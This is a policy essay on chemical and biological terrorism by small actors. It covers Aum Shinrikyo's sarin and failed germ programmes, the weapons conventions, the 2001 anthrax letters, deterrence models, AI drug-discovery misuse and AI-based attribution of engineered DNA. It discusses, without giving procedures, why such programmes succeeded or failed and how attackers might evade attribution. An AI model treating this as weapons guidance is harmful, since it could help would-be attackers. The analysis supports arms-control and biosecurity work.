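Chemical weapons require no scarce input, comparable to fissile material, that governments could rely on guarding. Much of the equipment and many of the ingredients are ordinary industrial goods. The best-known small actor to exploit this was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. People cite the case as proof both that small groups can make weapons of mass destruction and that they cannot, and each reading has some merit.

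### A sect with laboratories

The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed sect members in a Tokyo prison. Many were awaiting execution, visits lasted an hour at most, and the rules forbade recording. The head of the biological programme did not talk to the team, so the account of his work relies on colleagues who saw parts of it.

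The sect grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened in 1984. It had about 1,300 members in 1987 and about 4,000 two years later. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, when the sect also controlled some two dozen properties there and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. (Bleek worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.) Members who took vows gave the sect everything they owned, and newcomers paid thousands of dollars for rites such as drinking Asahara's blood.

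Several of the leaders had scientific training. Hideo Murai had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo had done genetic research at Kyoto University's virus centre, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a physician. Aum recruited them before it sought mass death, and so avoided the difficulty that a group with that aim might have in attracting able scientists. Tsuchiya first went to an Aum yoga session with a friend in April 1989, and had what he took to be an out-of-body experience there. According to a 1995 US Senate staff report, he also reportedly liked Aum's research facilities better than his university's.

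Aum's violence escalated gradually. In 1988 the leaders secretly burned the body of a member who had drowned by accident. Early in 1989 they strangled his friend, who wanted to leave and might have talked. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Afterwards an aide read the killers the law that prescribed death for such crimes. They carried on, and their shared guilt made it harder for any of them to leave. Danzig and colleagues found that nobody openly resisted when the leaders later turned to biological and chemical weapons.

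The sect also had legal protection. In April 1989 it asked the Tokyo government to recognise it as a religious corporation, a status that brought tax advantages and shielded it from state interference. Officials refused at first because parents had complained about children who had joined as minors. Members then confronted the officials, demonstrated, and threatened to sue the governor. Tokyo gave way in August, by which time the sect had killed one of its own members.

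The sect then put up 25 candidates, including Asahara, in the February 1990 parliamentary election and spent about $7 million on the campaign. Asahara won 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation turned the sect from preparing to survive an apocalypse to trying to start one.

### What the programmes produced

Bleek estimates that the sect spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of the money went to unrealistic projects, such as buying land in Australia, where members hoped to find uranium for a nuclear weapon, and visiting an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's notes on earthquake machines. The chemical and biological programmes were more serious. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped to staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

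The biological programme failed. In 1990 the sect tried to produce botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that bacteria make. Danzig and colleagues estimate its output at up to 450 tonnes of liquid, though most of this was the broth in which the bacteria were supposed to grow. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival sect's headquarters, and nobody fell ill. A member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms. In 1993 the sect tried anthrax, spraying tonnes of slurry from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets may have died, but no person is known to have been harmed.

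The anthrax came from a strain used in vaccines. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a dangerous strain of either microbe, and would probably have failed anyway because its methods of growing and spraying the material were so crude. Rosenau, in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), concludes that a biological weapon may be far harder to make than many people had claimed. Endo was also the wrong kind of specialist, a virologist working with bacteria. At the launch of the CNAS study, Danzig said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

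The sect had more success with sarin, partly because it could buy the equipment and materials on the open market, but its chemists never managed to produce sarin in bulk. The first edition of the CNAS study, in 2011, reported that the sect's large sarin plant had produced a small amount. After further interviews, Danzig and colleagues withdrew this claim and concluded that the sect had made all of its sarin in laboratories. The plant, the sect's largest investment in chemical weapons, therefore contributed nothing to the death toll. Nakagawa told Danzig's team that the sect would have reached mass production within a few years. He was a doctor who saw the chemical work only intermittently, so his forecast is not strong evidence, but the sect had recovered from many earlier failures and accidents.

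The two sarin attacks killed 20 people by CNAS's count. For Tokyo alone, Japan's Ministry of Justice gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, based on the number of victims who received relief payments. The toll, though terrible, was tiny for a group that wanted to bring about the end of the world and had spent about five years and millions of dollars on the means to do it.

The sect's organisation helps explain this. Confining the work to the leadership helped keep it secret but cut the programmes off from people with the skills they lacked. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Asahara's authority meant the programmes were funded quickly, but the money went to people poorly placed to judge what was feasible, and some of them exaggerated their progress to please him. States also have trouble acquiring tacit knowledge, but they can order hundreds of specialists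 into a secret programme and keep them there, whereas a sect that hires an outside expert risks being reported to the police.

### How much the police noticed

The police had several chances to notice what Aum was building. A sect badge lay in the Sakamotos' home. When detectives called on the sect 16 days after the murders, Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany, and the inquiry stalled. Police also took samples of the slurry that fell from the roof in 1993, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

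Police action against the sect was limited but had a surprisingly large effect. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. CNAS quotes Danzig as saying that paranoia is "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes. This is encouraging for deterrence by denial, because the arrests delayed the sect by about two years even though the police did not know about the weapons work.

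Police pressure also helped prompt the subway attack, because by March 1995 the sect expected a major raid and wanted to disrupt it. The rushed timing probably reduced the death toll, since the sect had to use what its chemists could make at short notice. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) reports that the criminal case ended in July 2018, when Japan hanged Asahara and six other members.

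### What the Convention would have caught

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 but did not enter into force until April 1997, two years after the subway attack. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, which it defines by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a weapon unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine to treat water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The ban also covers newly invented poisons from the start, even if officials don't yet know about them.

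Compliance with a ban defined by purpose is hard to check, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Members declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, but none has ever done so. Each member must also pass laws that prohibit people on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do.

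If the Convention had been in force in 1993 with Japan as a member, its inspectors would probably still have missed Aum. They visit plants that governments declare, and the Japanese government could not have declared a plant it did not know about. The sect passed its main chemical building off as a shrine. A challenge inspection would have required a foreign government to suspect a Japanese religious group before Japan's own police acted on it, and then to accuse Japan of breaking the treaty.

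Controls on listed ingredients would have had a somewhat better chance of stopping Aum. A supplier who had to record what each customer wanted a chemical for might have been suspicious of an order from a yoga sect. But Aum was already using a dummy company to buy land and could have used others to buy chemicals, much as Khan's network hid its purchases behind front companies. The amounts were also a problem, because governments set their thresholds with factories in mind and all of Aum's sarin was made in laboratories.

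The Convention's duty to legislate would have helped most. In late 1994 police found chemical traces of sarin near the sect's compound, but no Japanese law banned making it, so they kept trying to build a case on other charges. Parliament passed the necessary laws within weeks of the Tokyo subway attack in March 1995, and Japan ratified the Convention that September. If those laws had existed earlier, the police could have searched the compound months sooner and might well have prevented the subway attack. It is more doubtful that they would have prevented the earlier attack in Matsumoto, which happened before the police had the evidence. A new law also would not have fixed lax policing, since murder was already illegal and the Sakamoto case had gone unsolved for five years.

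Rivalry between states explains almost none of the failure to stop Aum Shinrikyo, since the United States and Russia had both helped to negotiate the Convention. Aum could not have made its sarin without an open market for chemicals and equipment, but the failure lay mainly in Japan's laws and police work. The Convention requires its members to pass laws against chemical weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 later extended that duty to states outside it.

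### Destroyed stockpiles and continued use

The Convention has done very well against the weapons governments designed it for. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States was the last to finish, in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Damian Johnson, a director at Britain's Ministry of Defence, calls this "one of the great success stories of international arms control" in the ministry's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*.

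The success covers only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under a US-Russian plan, but its declaration was incomplete. A joint UN and OPCW investigation found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the OPCW's own investigators later blamed it for several other chemical attacks, including a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. More than a decade after Syria joined, with Bashar al-Assad out of power, the London conference still devoted a panel to dealing with his government's remaining programme. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told delegates that recent progress in Syria showed "successful multilateralism in action".

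In Syria, rivalry between the United States and Russia explains the institution's successes and failures much better than technology does. The two countries cooperated to remove most of the stockpile. But when the joint investigation began to name Syria as responsible for chemical attacks, Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council, and it ended in 2017. In 2018, the Convention's members voted over Russian objections to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures give governments more reason not to use chemical weapons, but they did not remove Assad's remaining weapons.

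The Convention is harder to enforce against Russia, which can veto action by the UN Security Council. Britain blamed Russian agents for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent, which later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used but did not name a culprit. Novichok agents were not on the Convention's schedules at the time, though they were covered by its general ban on toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. Members added them to the schedules in 2019. In Ukraine, the OPCW has found a riot-control agent in samples from the front, again without assigning blame. Police may use such agents, but the Convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Britain's Ministry of Defence accuses Russia of continuing to use chemical weapons in violation of the treaty.

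Islamic State is the closest successor to Aum. It made sulfur mustard, a blister agent from the First World War, and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015 and 2016. International investigators attributed attacks on the Syrian towns of Marea and Umm Hawsh to the group. These attacks injured far more people than they killed. Unlike Aum, Islamic State was safe from police raids because it held territory, including the city of Mosul with its university and workshops. But it still used an old and comparatively simple agent and never produced anything like a state arsenal. Its programme was possible mainly because two governments had lost control of territory. The Convention depends on governments to enforce their own laws, and it provides no good remedy where no government can.

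### The drug-discovery model and the OPCW's work on AI

In 2022 a short paper by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, made chemical weapons a standard example in debates about AI. A Swiss government laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how others might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's model normally helped its chemists avoid toxic molecules. The paper describes how the researchers had it look for toxic ones instead. The model proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than VX.

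King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from a co-author's university, called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. The paper showed convincingly that safety data can serve the opposite purpose, but it was much weaker evidence that chemical attacks had become easier. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the team made none of the molecules. A list of candidates does not supply ingredients, a working process or a means of dispersal. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) remarked drily that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. Aum's history supports him. German chemists had discovered sarin in the 1930s, so Aum's chemists already had a sufficiently poisonous molecule, but they struggled to make it in bulk and to spread it.

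The new molecules matter more for the Convention's lists. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon, but suppliers and customs officers have no reason to stop it, and detectors may not recognise it. This worries the expert group that the OPCW set up to study AI, which concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group also proposed that the OPCW use similar tools defensively, to find out which unlisted chemicals could become ingredients and how a new agent would appear to a detector.

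The OPCW group's concern about automated laboratories, where machines carry out work that a customer may be able to order remotely, is more relevant to what stopped Aum. The group found that these systems are still most common in advanced research settings, but that commercial versions are spreading. It warned that less reliance on tacit human expertise could change the signs by which authorities recognise a weapons programme. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, a US defence official, went further at the London conference, saying, in the Ministry of Defence's account, that very capable AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers" to chemical weapons. That account gives no measurements to support her claim, and the OPCW group's wording, that these tools "could" lower the barriers, fits the public evidence better. Measuring how much AI helps a novice requires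 controlled laboratory trials, and the best-known of those concern biology.

If automation replaces practical skill, it will ease the dilemma that held Aum back, because a secretive group could get expert work done without telling an expert its secret. It would also involve an outsider, the company that runs the laboratory. The OPCW group recommends keeping a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to companies that let the public use the tools without any checks. It also wants national authorities to have a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries. The OPCW cannot make a company check its customers. As with sarin in Japan in 1994, that would take a national law, and police or regulators willing to follow up on the company's reports.

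## The 2001 anthrax letters and the limits of deterrence

Deterrence by punishment works only if attackers expect to be identified. When somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the autumn of 2001, American investigators had no suspect, and they took seven years to settle on one. Japanese police, by contrast, already suspected Aum Shinrikyo when sarin killed commuters on the Tokyo subway.

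### The letters and the search for their sender

The main official account is the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Letters to NBC News and the New York Post were postmarked in New Jersey on 18 September, and letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy on 9 October. Another letter apparently went to a publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. The notes carried the date of the 11 September attacks and ended with "Allah is great". Twenty-two people contracted anthrax, half of them by inhaling spores, and five died. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms.

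For years investigators did not know whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist organisation, a domestic group or one person. The notes pointed to Islamist terrorists, and some press reports blamed Iraq. The FBI and the postal inspectors interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents and considered over 1,000 people as possible suspects.

In August 2002 the public learned that one of these people was Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at USAMRIID, the US Army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. His work had given him access to Ames, the strain of anthrax in the letters. He seemed to know how someone might spread anthrax by post, and during 2001 he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. All of this had an innocent explanation, since biodefence researchers often wrote scenarios of such attacks for training, and Hatfill was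 taking the antibiotic for a persistent infection. The FBI cleared him only after genetic tests had led it to one batch of spores, RMR-1029, which USAMRIID kept in rooms he had never been able to enter.

Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID scientist, had created and maintained that batch. Investigators ruled out the other people with access and built a case against him. He had worked unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, the envelopes came from a post office in the Maryland and Virginia area, and prosecutors believed he had submitted a misleading sample. They also thought he had a motive, because his life's work on anthrax seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, though no jury heard the evidence.

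If the Justice Department is right that Ivins sent the letters, he already had a government laboratory, a government stock of spores and long experience of handling them, so the attack did not depend on anthrax becoming easier to make. Better relations with Moscow or Baghdad would not have stopped him either. The failure lay in how the US Army supervised people it trusted with dangerous material. A treaty could have done little about that, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and permits defensive research.

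### How far the science supported the case

In 2008 the FBI asked the US National Academies to review its laboratory work. The National Research Council published the resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* in 2011.

When scientists cultured bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest because of mutations. The key test relied on these variants. The FBI had tests developed for four of them, then collected samples of the Ames strain from laboratories around the world and checked which samples contained the same variants. A sample with all four might be related to the powder in the letters.

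The reviewers agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. They also found no sign of an additive to make the powder spread more easily, which would have suggested a more sophisticated programme. But they considered the link to RMR-1029 weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The results were consistent with that origin but did not demonstrate it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The instructions for submitting samples had been too loose to ensure that every laboratory prepared them the same way. The department had also overstated the evidence that Ivins's disputed sample came from another source.

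One foreign lead remained unresolved. Near the end of its review, the committee learned that investigators had taken samples at an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some but not all tests found traces of Ames DNA, and no living anthrax bacteria grew from the samples. The committee asked for a more thorough scientific review of the data, including the classified data.

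The committee mainly concluded that the available science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not examine the detectives' evidence, so its report does not show that the FBI had the wrong man. The genetic work did narrow the search from everyone who had the Ames strain to a small group of people, but investigators needed alibis, laboratory records and emails to identify one suspect. The FBI called the inquiry "one of the largest and most complex in the history of law enforcement", according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), and few countries could mount anything similar.

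### When punishment deters

Let *a* be the chance of attribution, *C* the cost that the victim then imposes, and *G* the gain the attacker expects from the attack. Punishment deters if

a × C > G

All three are the attacker's own estimates, so a government's confidence that it can trace an attack does not deter an attacker who believes it cannot. Dividing both sides by *C* shows that deterrence requires a chance of attribution greater than *G*/*C*. In the invented example below, each attacker expects to gain 10 units.

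| Attacker | Cost if identified | Chance of attribution | Expected cost | Attribution needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | more than 1% |
| Group without territory | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | more than 67% |
| Attacker willing to die | 2 | 95% | 1.9 | impossible |

A state has cities, armed forces and a government to lose, so even a small chance of exposure outweighs the gain. The group can lose money and leaders, but it has no capital to bomb and its members can scatter. It attacks at the assumed 50% chance of exposure. If investigators could raise that chance to 70%, the expected cost would rise to 10.5 and the group would hold back. Someone willing to die has so little left to lose that even certain exposure would not deter them, and an attacker who wants fame would count exposure as part of the gain.

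Better forensics therefore strengthen deterrence most in the middle case. They add little against states that already fear retaliation and nothing against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Ivins does not fit well into any row. A scientist with a secure job has plenty to lose, and using a weapon of mass destruction is among the gravest federal crimes. If he sent the letters, the likeliest reason the threat of punishment failed to deter him is that he thought the FBI would not catch him, and for seven years he would have been right. The Justice Department also says he had obsessions and worsening mental illness, so he may not have been weighing risks and gains in this way.

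The formula also assumes that victims punish only the guilty. Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *b* that it will be blamed for an attack it did not commit. By staying out, it avoids only the extra risk, so the condition becomes

(a − b) × C > G

If the state in the table has a 20% chance of being punished when guilty and a 15% chance when innocent, attacking adds only 50 to its expected losses, rather than 200. If the two chances are equal, the threat of retaliation does not deter it, however severe. Retaliating quickly on thin evidence can therefore weaken deterrence as well as harm innocent people. The anthrax notes show how easily a sender can direct suspicion at someone else.

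### Sponsors, suppliers and defences

The most optimistic account of attribution concerns nuclear terrorism. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) argue that a government would not give terrorists a nuclear weapon in the hope of escaping blame. A Belfer Center policy brief on their research, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reports that investigators traced 73% of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the group responsible. The figure was 97% for attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

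Tracing the group would then lead to its sponsor, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. When the article appeared, Lieber and Press counted Pakistan as the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to near weapons grade has since complicated the list, but it is still short.

They also doubt that a victim would wait for proof. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* describes their example, in which Hezbollah attacks Israel with weapons that Israel suspects Iran supplied. They find it hard to imagine Israel's leaders sparing Tehran because of lingering doubts. Willingness to act on suspicion makes retaliation more credible, but it also raises the chance that an innocent state suffers, which is the *b* in the second formula.

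Lieber and Press are probably right about deliberate transfers. A state has so much to lose that their conclusion would hold even if attribution rates were far below 97%. The rates are less informative about biological attacks because they come from ordinary terrorism, where a bombing is clearly an attack and the group responsible often claims it. A deliberate outbreak may look natural for weeks. The anthrax letters killed five people, too few to count towards the 97%, and the finding about who sent them is still disputed.

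The argument also leaves out weapons that a government did not mean to hand over. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) raises this objection in its title. Terrorists might steal material, or buy it from an official acting for himself, as some accounts say Khan was. A victim could also threaten to punish careless owners. That would give governments a reason to guard their stocks, but also to hide a theft, even though an early warning might help recover the material.

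Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins made a broader case for deterrence in a 2002 RAND study, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*. They treat a terrorist organisation as a system of leaders, recruiters, financiers, suppliers and supporters, many of whom, unlike the attacker, are not ready to die. A supplier who would lose 50 times the expected profit from a sale if caught should refuse once the chance of detection exceeds 2%. The workshops and brokers in Khan's network had businesses and freedom to lose, and so do the people who move money for armed groups.

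This approach works well against plots that need many people. It works less well as technology reduces the number of helpers an attacker needs, because there are fewer people who might be frightened off. According to the FBI, Ivins needed no helpers. His employer had already given him access to the spores, so he didn't have to find a supplier.

Deterrence by denial does not require attribution, because it lowers the expected gain, which is the value of a successful attack multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose that success is worth 20 and the attacker has a 50% chance of it, which gives the gain of 10 in the table. If vaccines, air filters and quick treatment cut the chance to 10%, the gain falls to 2. The group without territory then holds back, because its expected loss of 7.5 is greater than the gain. The attacker willing to die still goes ahead, because his expected loss is only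 1.9, but his attack is a fifth as likely to succeed as before.

The anthrax response shows the value of such measures and the harm that delaying them can do. Staff opened the letter to Senator Daschle on 15 October, but the Brentwood postal centre in Washington did not close until 21 October. Thomas Morris, who worked there, died that day, and his colleague Joseph Curseen died the next. Treating postal workers sooner might have saved both men, and officials could have done this without knowing who had sent the letter, as long as they knew its route.

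Recovery took far longer, with Brentwood reopening after 26 months and the contaminated centre in New Jersey after 41. A city with spare sorting capacity and a tested method of decontamination would suffer less from the same attack, so resilience also reduces what an attacker can hope to gain. But the defender has to pay for resilience at every likely target, whether or not an attack comes.

### Tracing a pathogen in 2026

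The anthrax letters were plainly deliberate, because someone had put the powder in envelopes. When people fall ill without such evidence, investigators must determine whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or an attack before they can attribute it to anyone. If someone altered the pathogen, investigators can then look for signs of who did it.

Most AI research on the subject addresses the last step. Engineers who modify DNA make many small choices, such as which parts to use and how to join them, and laboratories develop habits in how they make them. A program trained on thousands of labelled sequences can learn to recognise these habits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) reports that the best system in a 2021 competition picked the correct laboratory from more than 1,300 candidates in 81.9% of cases. In 2020, researchers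 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified the correct country of origin from 33 candidates more than 75% of the time.

These results are impressive, but they concern plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and that laboratories share openly. Few engineered pathogen genomes are public, so there is little data for training or testing a comparable system on pathogens. The article suggests starting with harmless viral carriers used in medicine. Addgene, a public plasmid repository, holds over 1,000 of these carriers, and the article estimates that a highly capable system would need ten to a hundred times as many, with at least ten examples from each of several thousand laboratories.

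The competition also guaranteed that the correct laboratory was on the list. A secret laboratory would not be on such a list, and most high-security laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens would also be missing, because they seldom contribute to public repositories. If half of all cases came from unlisted laboratories and the program always named a listed one, it would name an innocent laboratory in that half, and its accuracy would fall from 81.9% to about 41%. A system for real investigations therefore has to be able to return "unknown".

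A careful attacker could make attribution harder still by using one of the modern techniques that leave no detectable join in the DNA, or by imitating another laboratory's habits to leave a false trail. The person who made the weapon may also not be the one who used it, as with leaked cyber tools. The Bulletin article argues that attribution systems should show which pieces of DNA they based their results on, as Rice University's PlasmidHawk program does, because governments are unlikely to impose sanctions based on software results that nobody can check.

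None of these systems would have solved the anthrax case, since nobody had engineered the bacteria. Microbial forensics, an older field that grew up around that investigation, compares natural strains and batches. The National Research Council noted in 2011 that newer molecular methods were already more sensitive and precise than those the FBI had used. Better sequencing still requires a reference collection, and the FBI had to assemble its own by subpoena after people had died. An up-to-date collection would save years, but its loss would be dangerous, and laboratories abroad would have to agree to contribute.

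American preparations have been slow. In *Statement for the Record*, George (2023) told Congress that the country lacked both a plan and an apparatus for finding out how biological events began. She directed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled forensics and attribution. A later report from the commission, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, finds that attribution has advanced since 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack. It also warns that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of attribution. The accuracy figures published so far describe cooperative laboratories and intact samples, so they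 offer little guide to how an investigation would go against someone trying to hide.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

A correct attribution is of limited use if other governments do not believe it. An accusation from Washington or Moscow about a biological attack would meet immediate suspicion, so an independent investigation would be valuable. The only international rules for such an investigation are those of the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in 1987.

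Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, any UN member can report an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The Secretary-General may then send a team to establish the facts and must report the results to all members (UNODA, *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*). The OPCW handles most chemical cases, so the mechanism is mainly for biological ones. According to the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF (2026), the Secretary-General alone has authority over the mechanism and does not need a Security Council decision, so no permanent member can veto an investigation.

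But the mechanism has no standing team of inspectors. Governments nominate people and laboratories, and the UN calls on them when it needs them. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories on the roster in July 2026. A basic course in Johannesburg that month trained 16 of the experts. It was the seventh since 2022, so if the others were about the same size, a little over 100 people have taken one. Governments such as Canada and Britain fund much of the training through voluntary contributions. A pilot simulation exercise was due to begin only at the end of November.

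The mechanism also does not provide full attribution. The team that went to Syria under it in 2013 confirmed the use of sarin at Ghouta, but its mandate did not include identifying who used it. The Secretary-General also cannot force a government to admit a team. If a small actor caused an outbreak in a country with weak laboratories, and that country asked for help, outside experts could establish much more than local officials could alone, but the local police would still have to find the attacker.

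Russia has pressed for changes to the rules for several years. In 2023, its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres asking him to review principles and procedures that Moscow considers outdated (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024). Russia and 17 other states, including China, Iran, Belarus and Algeria, repeated the request in a joint statement on 20 October 2026. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes their call for a review of "the existing rules and procedures" that the UN published in 1989.

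A similar statement from the previous October, Russia and 16 other states' *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025), explains the reasoning at more length. It cites scientific advances and new threats such as chemical and biological terrorism. It notes that nobody has updated the guidelines since the General Assembly endorsed them in 1990, apart from revising a few technical points in 2007. It adds that, under the guidelines, the Secretary-General is to review them periodically with the help of expert consultants.

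The stated case for revising the rules is reasonable. They date from 1990, before most of modern genetics, and were written with wars between states in mind more than attacks by small groups. Other governments still have reason to be cautious, because Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation in Syria. Neither statement asks for the Security Council to take control, and any revised text would go to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. But reopening the rules would still let governments bargain over who may investigate and what counts as evidence. A narrower update of the technical appendices, like the one in 2007, would add newer forensic methods without opening the Secretary-General's independence to negotiation.

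## Synthetic DNA and the Biological Weapons Convention

The UN's investigators can start work only after somebody reports an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is meant to prevent attacks and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It has no inspectors, so its members largely take one another's word that they are obeying it. Screening by companies that make DNA to order is a newer control and may do more good against small actors. These companies can check who is buying and what the DNA codes for before they ship it, and the US government issued new rules for these checks in November 2026.

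### A ban without inspectors

NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) summarises the Convention as banning states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring, stockpiling or using biological and toxin weapons. Like the later Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine. Each member must outlaw such weapons on its own territory, and the treaty applies to small actors only through those national laws.

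A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members have also agreed to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the declarations that are submitted.

The Soviet Union helped draft the ban and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts how investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind from a military plant. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

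In 1995 the Convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. It would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, allow visits to some of them, and accept investigations of suspected breaches. That July the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In December, barely two months after the anthrax investigation began, the United States asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

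The 2001 talks on inspections under the Convention failed mainly because governments disagreed about whether the benefits of visiting laboratories outweighed the risk of exposing sensitive information. A visit thorough enough to show that a laboratory is innocent may also reveal information its operators want to protect, and the American objections concerned what an inspector could learn. Rivalry between the major powers was not the main cause, since Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms that year. Nor was a sudden fall in the cost of the technology, since nobody had yet published the synthesis of a virus from made-to-order DNA.

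The protocol would have done little about small actors in any case. Its inspectors, like those of the OPCW, would have visited declared sites and so missed Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories. The US Army laboratory that the FBI linked to the anthrax letters would probably have been declared, but a scheduled visit to a legal defensive programme would have been unlikely to reveal what one trusted scientist was doing there at night.

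### Why biology strains verification

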